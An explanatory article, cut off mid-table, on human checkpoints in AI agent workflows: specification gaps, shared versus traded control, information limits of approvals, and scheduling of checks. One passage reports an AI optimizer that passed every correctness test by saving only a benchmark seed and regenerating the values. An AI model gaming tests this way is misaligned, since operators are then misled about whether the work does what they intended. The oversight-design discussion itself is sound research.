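# Human-in-the-loop checkpoints and the gap between what an operator intends and what an AI system does

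## What checkpoints, shared control and the specification gap are

A human-in-the-loop checkpoint is a point at which an automated workflow pauses and hands a decision to a person. Between checkpoints the workflow runs by itself, often with another AI model checking each step. The person at the checkpoint is the operator, who can direct or stop the system and on whose behalf it works. Engineers have studied such arrangements since the 1970s, first in undersea robots and industrial plants and later in aircraft and cars. Many AI agents, which are systems that use a language model and software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, now work this way too. The value of checkpoints depends largely on how much of what they want operators can convey to the system at those few points, and on whether they could convey more by working on the task with it throughout.

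Suppose the manager of a mail-order company tells an AI agent to clean up the customer database overnight. The agent merges duplicate entries, fixes malformed addresses and deletes every customer who has bought nothing for two years. The manager wanted to keep those customers because the sales team writes to them every spring, but never told the agent so.

Intent is what the operator wants from the task, including preferences and limits that the operator has never stated or not yet formed. The specification gap is the part of that intent that has not reached the system and so does not affect what it does. The manager's wish to keep lapsed customers was part of this gap. An execution error is a failure to carry out a correct instruction. If the manager had written "keep lapsed customers" and the agent had deleted them anyway because of a faulty date comparison, that would have been an execution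 error. The damage would look the same, but the remedy would differ, because a good test catches a faulty date comparison but can't check for a wish that nobody wrote into it.

A gap does not always cause damage. An agent that happens to leave lapsed customers alone has the same gap but does no harm. A system can also sometimes infer what the operator intends without an instruction. The agent might have learned enough from a data retention policy stored beside the database.

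An operator may know what they want but not state it. The manager knows about the spring mailing and would mention it if asked. Other wishes go unstated because the operator takes them for granted, such as keeping every order history attached to the right person. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this. An AI optimizer was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns whatever value a client has filed under a given key. It reached roughly six times the throughput and passed every correctness test by saving only the seed from which the benchmark generated its predictable values, then regenerating them on request. The requirements did not say that the store must keep the values its clients supply, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought to include this.

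Operators form some of their intentions only after they see results. The manager opens the cleaned database, finds that the agent has merged a married couple who share an email address into a single customer, and only then decides whether people in the same household should count as separate customers. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a company that realizes refunds need human approval only after its agent has processed the first four-figure one.

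These cases call for different help. A question can bring out what the operator already knows. Operators are more likely to notice what they take for granted when they see a concrete violation of it, since people often find it easier to judge a particular behavior than to state the general rule behind it. Some preferences form only when the operator sees results, so a checkpoint before the work starts is too early to catch them unless the agent can produce a sample.

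"Specification gap" has no settled meaning. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) uses the phrase for the lack of a machine-enforceable language in which a software team could tell agents which checks run, where a person must approve and which limits no agent may override. Even with such a language, an agent could still do something the team didn't intend.

Krentsel and colleagues don't use the term "specification gap" and instead separate two problems. The requirement gap is the difference between what the responsible people want and the requirements on record. The model gap is the difference between the real world and the assumptions that testers of the software make about it. A model gap could arise even if the manager wanted to delete every customer who had bought nothing for ten years and told the agent exactly that. The agent might test its script on a sample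 that holds all purchases in one table, while the live system keeps shop purchases in another. Loyal shop customers would then look inactive, and the script would delete them. The requirement gap is closer to the specification gap, but it compares intent with a written record, and people can also convey intent to a machine without writing, for instance by pushing on a steering wheel.

There is also an evaluation gap, which opens when a check misses an execution error and accepts software that breaks a stated requirement. A sound formal proof can close this gap when the requirements and assumptions are fixed. The requirement gap is harder to certify as closed, because somebody would have to show that the requirements permit exactly what the responsible people would accept in every relevant situation, and those people hold some of their standards tacitly and revise others as they learn. Krentsel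 and colleagues allow exceptions for tightly bounded tasks, such as an 8-bit adder, where the only thing anyone wants is the correct sum. A customer database is not so tightly bounded. Krentsel and colleagues argue that no one can prove the requirement gap is closed in ordinary work, but their argument does not establish how large it is.

### Sharing and trading control

The comparison between checkpoints and continuous joint work goes back to underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) distinguishes two ways for a person operating a machine from a distance to divide the work with a computer. In shared control, the person and the computer work on the same task at the same time, each continuously affecting the result, as when a person guides a robot arm while the computer steadies it. In traded control, they work on the same task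 at different times, as when a person presses a button, lets the computer unscrew a nut and then takes back control of the arm.

People have since used the word "shared" much more broadly. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) notes that even specialists apply it to any imperfect automation in which a person has a vital role, although in many such cases the person only monitors while the machine does the work, which is traded control. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed a narrower definition to limit such use. It requires a person and a robot to interact in a single ongoing cycle of perceiving and acting, on a changing task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. This excludes traded control, because the person and the robot are not active together. It also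 excludes warning systems and decision aids, because they add to what the person perceives but the person then acts alone. Computers that stabilize a high-performance aircraft beyond the limits of a pilot's own control are excluded too, because the pilot could not do that part of the job without them.

Abbink and colleagues add a design rule that a person and an automated system sharing control should each be able to detect immediately how the other is changing their intended action, before the outcome reveals it. Haptic shared control is the clearest example because both apply force to the same physical control, such as a steering wheel. A driver who steers left and feels the wheel pull right knows immediately that the car's controller is following another path, and the controller's sensors register the driver's resistance just as quickly.

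A checkpointed workflow has no such channel. The agent acts alone until it reaches a checkpoint, where it stops and the operator decides. This is traded control, and adding ten more checkpoints would make the trades more frequent, but control still wouldn't be shared. One job can involve both kinds of control. A driver who feels guiding forces on the wheel while adaptive cruise control manages the speed is sharing the steering and trading the speed. For the database, the nearest thing to sharing would be a manager and an agent sorting the same records side by side, each seeing and correcting the other's marks as they appear. This is an analogy, because Abbink and colleagues wrote about machines that act physically, and it doesn't establish how far results from steering wheels apply to software.

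Traded control lets the operator attend to something else, or sleep. Abbink and colleagues think it may be preferable when the person has enough time to get back into the task and the system can reliably identify every situation that needs a person and announce it in time. De Winter and his co-authors disagree among themselves about whether driving meets those conditions. The overnight job easily meets the first condition, since a database can wait until morning, but does poorly on the second. To hand the decision back, the agent would have to recognize that deleting lapsed customers is a matter for the manager, and it would need the missing intent to recognize that.

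Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, describe the same difficulty in terms of control engineering. They model person and machine as two coupled loops, each of which takes in information about the current state, compares it with a reference (a goal or standard), and acts to reduce the difference. The manager's reference includes the lapsed customers but the agent's does not, so the same half-finished table can look right by one standard and wrong by the other. Schrills and Franke warn against reducing the human in the loop to a "static checkpoint" and recommend that designers examine how person and system combine at every stage of the loop. They offer the model as a way to organize design questions and say that it still needs empirical validation.

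### Kinds of checkpoint

Checkpoints differ in when they come and in what they put before the operator.

| Checkpoint | What the operator decides | In the database job |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Whether to accept, change or reject a whole plan before work starts | The agent lists its steps at 6 p.m., one of them "remove inactive accounts" |
| Permission prompt | Whether to allow or refuse one action | The agent requests permission to delete 41,200 rows |
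| Clarifying question | Which reading of the instruction is right | The agent asks whether "clean up" covers people with no recent orders |
| Scheduled review | Whether the work so far may continue, at an interval set beforehand | The agent stops after every 10,000 records and shows a sample |
| Review at the end | Whether to accept the finished result | The manager compares the old and new databases in the morning |

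The range of answers a person can give at a checkpoint matters as much as the timing. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort human-in-the-loop systems by what the person's answer can change. In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the machine finish or halt it. In endpoint action, the machine does its part and the person then makes one final choice. In involved interaction, the person answers several times along the way, and each answer can change the outcome. In their example, a route planner can present one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or involve the driver throughout, from the early choices about where and when to travel to the number of stops.

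In these terms, two checkpoints with the same name can give a person different amounts of influence over the result. Plan approval is trivial monitoring if the manager can only accept or cancel, but an editable plan lets the manager remove one line and keep the rest. A permission prompt is trivial monitoring if a refusal ends the job. If the agent responds to a refusal by archiving the rows instead, the answer has changed the result. Even involved interaction is still trading, because the machine and the person take turns.

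Krentsel and colleagues propose rules for placing some of these pauses. An agent should look for borderline cases in which two plausible readings of the requirements lead to different behavior, and ask about those. It should also escalate cases on which earlier human judgments give no clear guidance. Irreversible actions should require explicit approval, and when nobody is available to answer, the agent should take only reversible ones. Under these rules, the overnight agent would have marked the lapsed customers as inactive and left the deletion for the morning. The instruction would still have omitted the manager's wish to keep them, but the manager could have stated it then, before anything was deleted.

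### Consent, exception and the AI supervisor

Checkpoints differ in whether the machine may act when the person doesn't respond. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits until the person agrees, while under management by exception it acts unless the person objects. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods's 1999 study of air traffic control, places the two next to each other on a ten-level list of supervisory control adapted from Sheridan. At level five, the machine carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the supervisor vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Software engineers similarly distinguish a human in the loop, whose approval the agent waits for, from a human on the loop, who watches and steps in when something looks wrong.

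If the manager is asleep, a system that requires consent holds the deletion and sits idle until morning. A system that works by exception, with a ten-minute veto, deletes the customer records at 2 a.m., because no reply counts as agreement even when the manager never saw the message.

Management by exception began as advice for running companies. Dekker and Woods quote Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 wanted managers to receive only condensed reports in which an assistant had already pointed out every departure from past averages or standards. Computers later took over the assistant's job. Dekker and Woods see a problem in deciding what counts as an exception. They reserve the word for a judgment about how well somebody is handling a situation, and call a mere deviation in the process an anomaly. A threshold can flag an anomaly, such as a table that loses a fifth of its rows in an hour. But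 a row count can't show whether the loss is useful cleanup or a mistake, because that depends on what the manager wants.

In agent workflows, the assistant's job increasingly falls to an AI supervisor, a model that checks an agent's actions between checkpoints and decides which go ahead. Some coding agents already work this way. The process language of Prifti and colleagues shows how this reduces the number of human decisions. Validators grade each piece of work as a pass, a warning or a blocker. A warning sends the work back to the agent for a limited number of repairs. A person must decide only when no agent may resolve the violation or when the repair attempts have run out.

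Such a supervisor can catch many execution errors but is less effective against the specification gap. Krentsel and colleagues point out that reviewers who work from the same requirements, assumptions and context as the agent can be misled by the same omission. A supervisor that has only the instruction "clean up the customer database" has little reason to block the removal of inactive customers. Training it on the manager's past decisions would help somewhat, but it could match every recorded decision and still get an unfamiliar case wrong.

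### What a person who only monitors can know

When a decision comes back to the operator, they need situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in the task, what it means and what is likely to follow. To decide on the request to delete 41,200 rows, the manager has to know that the rows are lapsed customers, that deleting them ends the spring mailing, and that the last backup containing them expires at the weekend. Without those facts, the manager can answer the prompt, but the answer can't reflect what they intend. Automation often erodes situation awareness, but de Winter and colleagues mention experiments in which automated driving improved it, apparently because drivers with a reason to stay attentive had more attention to spare.

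The classic account of how human control erodes is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on chemical plants and similar industrial processes. Designers automate whatever they can, leaving the operator mainly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation itself makes people bad at both tasks.

Vigilance studies have found that when very little happens on a visual source of information, even a highly motivated person cannot watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor it instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

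Operators who ran a plant by hand had a mental model of it, made up more of predictions and earlier decisions than of raw readings. The model took time to build, so some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only been monitoring lacks this model, and must act on minimal information if they have to take over urgently. The skills they need to take over have also faded from lack of use.

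If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer makes it too quickly, and using too many factors, for anyone to verify in real time that it is applying its rules correctly. The operator can only judge at a "meta-level" whether the decisions seem acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is also unclear whose decision should stand when the two disagree. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring an impossible task. One remedy in the paper is to make the computer decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

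Bainbridge reasons from earlier studies and industrial experience, and reports no experiment of her own. Her argument also applies unevenly to checkpoints. A checkpoint alerts the operator and the agent waits, so the half-hour limit on watching matters less than it does in a control room. The lack of a working picture matters more, because a manager prompted at 3 a.m. has seen none of the night's work. The impossible task is checking whether the machine is following its rules, which is a question about execution. Bainbridge leaves the operator to judge whether the result is acceptable. A checkpoint needs this judgment most, because it concerns intent, on which the manager is the authority rather than the agent, but the manager must be able to see enough to make it.

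Frequent checkpoints create nearly the opposite problem from the control room, where the plant operator's attention fails because almost nothing happens. A manager who has allowed thirty harmless file edits in a row may hardly read the thirty-first request. This decline in attention to a repeated request is called habituation, and it means an operator can be present at every checkpoint and still convey very little about what they want.

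## How much of an intention one checkpoint can carry, in theory

A manager who can only approve or reject can give an agent just two different answers, however much they know about their customers. Information theory can express that limit as a number. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) treats a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and, when all are equally likely, measures its information by the logarithm of the size of the set. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Singling out one of four equally likely possibilities takes two bits, and singling out one of 1,024 takes ten.

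Most possibilities are not equally likely. Entropy measures the average uncertainty about an outcome in bits and takes the probabilities into account:

H = −Σ p log2 p

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because an observer who always guesses heads is usually right.

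Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another, on average. Between the manager's intent and the manager's answer, it equals the entropy of the answer minus the uncertainty about the answer that would remain for somebody who knew the intent perfectly. Misreadings and stray clicks make up that remainder. It can't be negative, so an answer never carries more bits about the intent than its own entropy. If the manager rejects a request with probability r, the ceiling is

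H(r) = −r log2 r − (1 − r) log2(1 − r)

This is one bit when r is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10%, 0.29 bits at 5% and 0.08 bits at 1%. At a rejection rate of 5%, a rejection can carry 4.3 bits, but only one request in twenty is rejected, and each of the other nineteen answers carries at most 0.07 bits. Usage records of coding agents give average rejection rates. Putting an average into the formula gives an upper limit, because the true figure is lower if the agent can foresee that some requests are more likely to be rejected than others.

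A choice among k options carries at most log2 k bits, and only if the agent considers all k equally likely beforehand.

### Ten undecided preferences

Suppose the instruction to clean up the customer database leaves ten yes-or-no preferences open, such as whether to keep lapsed customers, whether a married couple with one email address counts as one customer, and whether a newer postal address replaces an older one. If yes and no are equally likely for each, and knowing one answer doesn't help the agent guess another, there are 1,024 equally likely combinations, so the specification gap for these ten preferences is ten bits of missing information.

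An agent can usually guess preferences better than a coin toss. If it guesses each of the ten correctly with probability 0.9, each leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so about 4.7 bits are missing before it asks the manager anything. That is less than half of the 10 bits missing with coin tosses. But the agent gets all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), and on average it gets one wrong. Fewer bits would be missing if the preferences were correlated. For example, a cautious manager might want to keep lapsed customers and also prefer archiving to deletion.

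The agent could put all ten guesses into a plan and ask for one approval. If the manager reads everything and rejects any plan with a mistake in it, they will reject 65% of such plans, and the answer carries 0.93 bits. An approval settles all ten preferences, but a rejection leaves the agent more uncertain than before, with 5.8 bits still unknown, because it rules out the combination the agent thought most likely without showing which part was wrong.

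A multiple-choice question with four options could cover two of the preferences, with one option for each combination. It would carry two bits if each preference were equally likely to go either way, but only 0.94 bits if the agent was already 90% sure of each. That is almost exactly what the approval carries, although the question always settles two preferences and leaves the other eight open. Covering all ten this way would take 1,024 options. Ten tick boxes on one screen allow the same 1,024 answers and are easy to fill in, so a single checkpoint could in principle recover all the missing bits.

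A written correction can carry far more information. A teletype could send 105 bits in the 21 characters of "Keep lapsed customers", but nearly all of that capacity is spent spelling out a sentence that settles one yes-or-no preference. The agent can learn more from what the manager leaves out. If it knows that the manager checked all ten guesses and would have mentioned every mistake, a sentence correcting one guess confirms the other nine, and the agent receives all 4.7 bits. But if the manager stopped reading at the first mistake, the other nine remain uncertain.

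In a written correction, a manager can also raise an eleventh preference that is not on the agent's list. The 4.7 bits do not include it, because they count only the agent's uncertainty about questions it already has. A manager who can only pick from the agent's options cannot raise it.

How much the agent gains also depends on how it interprets the answer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose that a robot treat every piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, including options that nobody displayed. They assume that the person picks option c with probability

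P(c) = exp(β V(c)) / Σ exp(β V(c′))

Here V(c) is how much the person values the behavior that the option leads to, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. When β is zero, the person answers at random. A manager who answers this way rejects half of all requests, so H(r) is a full bit, yet the agent learns nothing about what the manager wants. The ceiling can therefore be far above what an inattentive operator conveys.

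Under this model, a person who switches a robot off has chosen stopping it over letting it continue, so the robot should infer that continuing would have been worse. The same reasoning applies to language. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues extend this to the choice between kinds of feedback. If the manager could have edited the plan but canceled the job instead, the agent can infer that the plan was probably not worth repairing. This only works if the agent is right about which options the manager was choosing between. If the manager never noticed the edit button, the agent can't draw that conclusion from the cancellation.

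### The person as a two-stage channel

The ten-preference calculation assumed that the manager could judge every guess perfectly and that only the form of the answer limited what they could convey. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) drops that assumption and models the person as a channel with two stages. The latent target, what the person truly wants in a given case, shapes their judgment, which then shapes the feedback the system receives. Each stage has a capacity in bits. The feedback can't contain more information about the target than the stage with the smaller capacity can transmit, because the second stage can't restore what the first one lost.

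The two stages need different fixes. A manager who has looked through the records but has only an approve button needs a better way to answer, while one with an empty text box and a summary that reads "41,200 inactive accounts" needs to see more before forming a judgment worth writing down. Cao expects the judgment stage to have the lower capacity in most cases, based on research in economics and cognitive science on how people simplify decisions, but does not measure either capacity.

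From this model, Cao derives a floor under the system's average error. Suppose there are M equally likely targets and each has its own suitable action. The right action costs at most ε on a scale from zero to one, and any wrong action costs at least ε + Δ. If C is the capacity of the channel in bits, then

average error ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1) / log2 M)

whenever the right-hand side is positive. For the ten evenly open preferences, M is 1,024 and log2 M is ten. If any wrong preference counts as complete failure, ε is zero and Δ is one. A single approve-or-reject answer has a capacity of at most one bit, so the agent must fail at least 80% of the time. The floor is loose here, because with only two possible answers the agent can be right in at most two cases out of 1,024. To get failures down to 10%, the channel would need at least eight bits.

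Cao concludes that more feedback data alone cannot push the error below the floor. In the model, the system receives only one feedback signal about each target, and every additional example concerns a new target. The floor therefore doesn't limit how much a person can convey about one target through repeated feedback. When a manager answers ten questions about the same database, the answers add up, and ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers could carry all ten bits.

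The floor also holds only if the context gives no clue about which of the M targets is real. An agent that guesses each preference with 90% accuracy fails 65% of the time without any checkpoint, which is below the supposed minimum of 80%, because it starts with better information than the theorem assumes. Cao also gives an upper limit on error that depends on the same capacity, but the two bound the same error only under matched conditions. Anyone applying the result would also have to check that wrong actions in their task cause at least some minimum loss.

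The judgment stage depends on what reaches the operator. Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, models two agents that follow the same events with different amounts of memory. The agent with less memory treats as the same some histories that the other can tell apart. In one example, the agent with more memory distinguishes 781 classes of history and the other only 289. If all the classes are equally common, Nixon's formula gives a threshold of about 1.4 bits per step, below which some of the sender's intent is lost whatever code the agents use. Nixon presents the application to people overseeing AI as a qualitative implication, but it fits the manager whose summary lists lapsed customers and fake sign-ups together as "inactive". The manager would keep one group and delete the other, but approving or rejecting treats both groups the same way.

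### What an AI learns from an override

An operator can convey what they want only if the AI sees how they respond. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models this as a game in which only the operator knows how much they value each outcome, and only the AI knows whether its proposed action is safe. In each round, the AI either acts or asks. At the same time, the operator decides whether they would trust it or step in if it asked. If the AI asks and the operator steps in, they can override the action, and that override is the AI's main evidence about their preferences. If the AI acts without asking, it never sees the operator's decision, so it learns nothing about what they want.

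Tong's main example is a warehouse robot about to make a fast retrieval from a high shelf. Its sensors have detected a partly collapsed bracket that the operator can't see from the floor. For this operator, the retrieval is worth −840 on average if the bracket is damaged and +430 if it is sound. They think the probability of damage is 30%, so the retrieval looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and they would let it go ahead. They would do the same if the robot asked, as long as they thought the question was routine. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, and the robot expects no correction from it, so it doesn't ask and will probably topple the stack.

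The robot considers its operator equally likely to be someone who would stop the retrieval if they knew about the bracket or someone who would accept it anyway. When questions seem routine, both kinds of operator would let the robot proceed. The chance of a rejection is zero, so H(r) is zero, and asking would not help the robot tell which kind of operator it has.

The result changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it finds a hazard. The first kind of operator would then stop it and the second would not, so the answer carries one full bit about the operator's preferences, and an approval is as informative as an override. Compared with never asking, the team gains an average of 96 per retrieval. A coding agent that requests permission for every file edit loses this advantage because its requests don't single out the dangerous actions. Tong suggests asking rarely so that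 each question is informative.

The operator can also learn from an accident. In the example, each retrieval from a damaged shelf has a 90% chance of ending in a toppled stack or a dropped item, and neither ever happens on a sound shelf. One accident is enough to correct the operator's belief about the robot. But the robot observes only the accident, not how much the operator minds it, so it remains just as uncertain about the operator's preferences.

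Tong proves these results for a simplified game and does not test them on real operators. The game also treats silence more strictly than some workflows need to. Jeon and colleagues, by contrast, count doing nothing as a choice when a person could have switched the robot off. Their treatment suits a manager who watches the agent work and is ready to stop it, because leaving it alone then conveys something. Tong's stricter treatment is a better fit when the manager sleeps through a ten-minute veto window and so makes no choice.

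### Importance and goals

Bits do not measure how much a preference matters. Shannon set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Suppose an agent must choose between two equally likely phone number formats, and a wrong choice costs $10 to fix. The agent is also 90% sure that it may delete lapsed customers' records, and a mistaken deletion would cost $50,000. Asking about the format yields a full bit and asking about the deletion only 0.47 bits, but the expected loss from guessing is $5 for the format and $5,000 for the deletion.

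An agent that chose its questions only to gain the most bits of information would therefore ask about the wrong things. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) analyzes a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain results and can give up some reward to ask a person about their preferences. An agent that first gathers as much information as possible spreads its effort evenly over all the actions, including those that already look poor. When it stops exploring, it may still have missed the best action, so its expected total loss keeps growing in proportion to time. Jeon and Van Roy prove that if the agent instead weighs the information it gains against the reward it gives up, its average loss per step shrinks toward zero.

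The measure is still useful as a limit. An answer that carries no information about the operator's intent can't improve any decision that depends on that intent, however much is at stake. But a small amount of information can be worth a great deal. A rejection can also be valuable because it blocks an action, since it saves the lapsed customers that night even if the agent learns nothing.

Another objection is that counting bits can make continuous shared control look far better than it is. A sensor that distinguishes 256 positions of a steering wheel and reads them 50 times a second has a capacity of 400 bits per second, while an approval conveys at most one bit. But successive readings are mostly predictable from one another, and much of the remaining information is about keeping the car in its lane. If the driver is heading for one of four equally likely towns, steering can convey at most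 two bits about which one, and it conveys none while all four routes follow the same road. A four-option question at the start would convey both bits at once.

Robots can sometimes infer a goal from an operator's continuous input, but a correction to a movement may contain no information about the goal. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a grid with a rug in the middle. The robot doesn't know how much the person cares about keeping off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a particular square. If the person pushes the robot's path away from the rug, the robot learns about the rug but not the destination, because a correction in this model bends the middle of the path and leaves both ends in place. A complete demonstration also gives information about the destination, since the person could have gone elsewhere.

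*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the full set of possible comparisons, in which a person ranks two possible courses of action, rules out more mistaken ideas of what the person wants than the full set of possible corrections. This is because a correction only compares what the robot did with a better path from the same starting point, while a comparison can involve any two paths. The proof does not establish that a single comparison rules out more than a single correction.

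The best format can also change as the agent learns. Jeon and colleagues ran simulations on 25-by-25 grids in which demonstrations narrowed the possibilities fastest at first, and comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning. Using both gave lower error than demonstrations alone and needed fewer queries than comparisons alone. The simulated person always answered in line with their true preferences, but real operators may not. In the database example, the manager would clean twenty records by hand before the job starts, then look at pairs of finished records and say which they prefer.

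## Models of when to return control, and a test of one

A checkpoint takes up the operator's time even when it catches nothing, so a workflow needs a rule for when one is worth having. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives such a rule for a single decision, using the example of LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

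There are four possible outcomes, because the program may act or wait and the user may or may not want the action. Horvitz gives each one a utility between zero and one. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then

value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

value of waiting = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

The two are equal at a threshold p*, and the program should act only above it. Solving for the threshold gives

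p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

Harm is what an unwanted action loses compared with waiting, and benefit is what a wanted action gains.

Deleting the lapsed customers in the database scores 1 if the manager wants them gone and 0 if not. Leaving them scores 1 if the manager wants to keep them and 0.8 otherwise, because somebody will have to delete them later. The harm from wrongly deleting them is 1 and the benefit from rightly deleting them is 0.2, so p* is 83%, and an agent that is 90% sure the manager wants them gone should delete them. If the agent can also ask, and a question takes time worth 0.05 and always gets the right answer, asking scores 0.95 either way. Asking is then the best choice when p is between 25% and 95%, so an agent that is 90% sure should ask.

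The utilities can change with the situation. Horvitz lowers the utility of an unwanted action when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. LookOut also waited longer to make an offer when a message was long, because its users took longer to read it. If the user ignored a question, the program apologized and withdrew.

The analysis so far covers a single action whose consequences the program can score immediately. In a chain of dependent steps, an early mistake can ruin every step that relies on it, and the harm from skipping a check depends on when the next one comes. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time might never be unsure enough about any one step to ask, yet its chance of completing ten steps without an error is about 60% (0.95^10). At 99% per step, the chance is about 90%.

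*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small gains in reliability per step make much longer runs possible. At 95% reliability per step, the longest run with at least an even chance of no error is 13 steps. At 99%, it is 68. This arithmetic assumes that every step is equally reliable, but the paper also found that language models' accuracy changes over a long run and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

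### How people look for an agent's mistakes

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a rule for when users should check an agent's work on a task with many steps. They first watched eight people supervise three publicly available agents (Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use). Each person had five tasks: booking travel, filling an online cart with pizza ingredients, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and cooking soup in the video game *Overcooked*. Participants checked every step of the first task but only the final result of the other four, thinking aloud as they looked for errors.

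Seven of the eight participants were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. Constant checking had little appeal either, and one would rather have done the task without the agent. Some of the agents let people take over at any time, but six participants said this left them unsure when to look.

Most people dealt with errors in the same order. They compared the final screen with what they expected (confirmation). If something was wrong, they went through the history from the beginning to find the first bad step (diagnosis). They told the agent how to fix it (correction) and waited while it repeated the work from there (redo). The most common fault was a mismatch between the agent's description of a step and what it had done. In one travel booking, the activity list gave the start date as July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9.

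People began diagnosing errors in 35 of the 40 trials and made a correction in 33. Two experienced *Overcooked* players skipped to the moments they suspected. In two of the invoice trials, people downloaded the spreadsheet and fixed it themselves, because the errors were small and nothing later depended on them.

### Placing the checks

Zhou and colleagues model a planned run of N actions. The run is correct only if every action so far was right, so later actions can't repair an error. The user's last confirmation establishes that the run was correct up to that point, but the scheduler has only probabilities that it is still correct after that. At each point, the scheduler can let the agent take the next action or ask the user to check, and the user always checks at the end.

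If the user finds everything in order, the scheduler treats all the earlier steps as correct. Otherwise the user returns to the last confirmed point and inspects one step at a time until the first error. Suppose the last confirmed step is i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish from i is then

T[i,j] = c + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × (D + x + R + V(m − 1))

Here c is the time the check takes. P is the probability that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right, which is the product of their separate probabilities. V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from j, and the scheduler finds it by comparing every possible next check.

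The sum covers each step m where the first error might have happened. F(m) is the probability that every step between i and m is right and m is wrong. D is the time to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m, x is the time to explain the correction, and R is the time to redo the steps from m to j. V(m − 1) is the shortest expected time to finish from the last good step. The formula uses it because the agent may get the repeated steps wrong again. The formula leaves out the time for the first run through the steps, which is the same under any schedule. The scheduler can also ignore x when it places checks, because each error needs a correction no matter when the user finds it.

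Each V depends on later ones, so the scheduler starts at the end and works backward. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps whose chances of being right are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a point, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

If the user has confirmed step 4, only the check after step 5 remains, which takes one unit of time. There is a 15% chance of an error, which adds two units (one to inspect the step and one to redo it) and returns the run to the same point. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), which gives 1.53. From step 3, the scheduler can check after step 4 or go straight to step 5, and the formula gives 2.96 with the extra check and 2.39 without it. Working back to the start gives the expected times in this table, with the best choice in each row in bold.

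| Last confirmed point | Next check after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |
| Step 1 | | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| Step 2 | | | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
| Step 3 | | | | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| Step 4 | | | | | **1.53** |

The best schedule checks after step 2 and again after step 5. The first check costs one unit. With probability 0.49 both steps are right and 3.22 units remain. Any error in this stretch costs three units to find and redo, because an error in step 1 takes less inspecting but more redoing than one in step 2. With probability 0.30 the error is in step 1 and the run returns to the start, and with probability 0.21 it is in step 2 and the run returns to step 1. Adding these up gives

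1 + 0.49 × 3.22 + 0.30 × (3 + 7.51) + 0.21 × (3 + 5.48) = 7.51

Checking after every step would take 9.0 units on average, and checking only at the end would take 9.7. The two unreliable steps come first, so it is better to check them before the agent builds on them. If the user finds an error in step 2, the row for step 1 applies, and the next check moves to step 3.

Zhou and colleagues also simulated a 16-step image-editing job. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the scheduler concentrated its checks there. When confirmation took longer toward the end, it spaced the later checks further apart. When all steps were equally reliable, it checked after almost every step if reliability was 70% or lower, but only once, at the end, if reliability was 99%.

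### The test

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised an agent on three kinds of task, once with intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. The agents were scripted so that speed and errors were the same in both conditions. The errors came from real failures, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item or going to the tomato dispenser instead of the onions. When participants clicked on the first wrong step, the agent redid everything from there.

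| Task | Steps | Assumed reliability per step | Time to redo a step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 20 seconds | 47.6 seconds (17.4%) |
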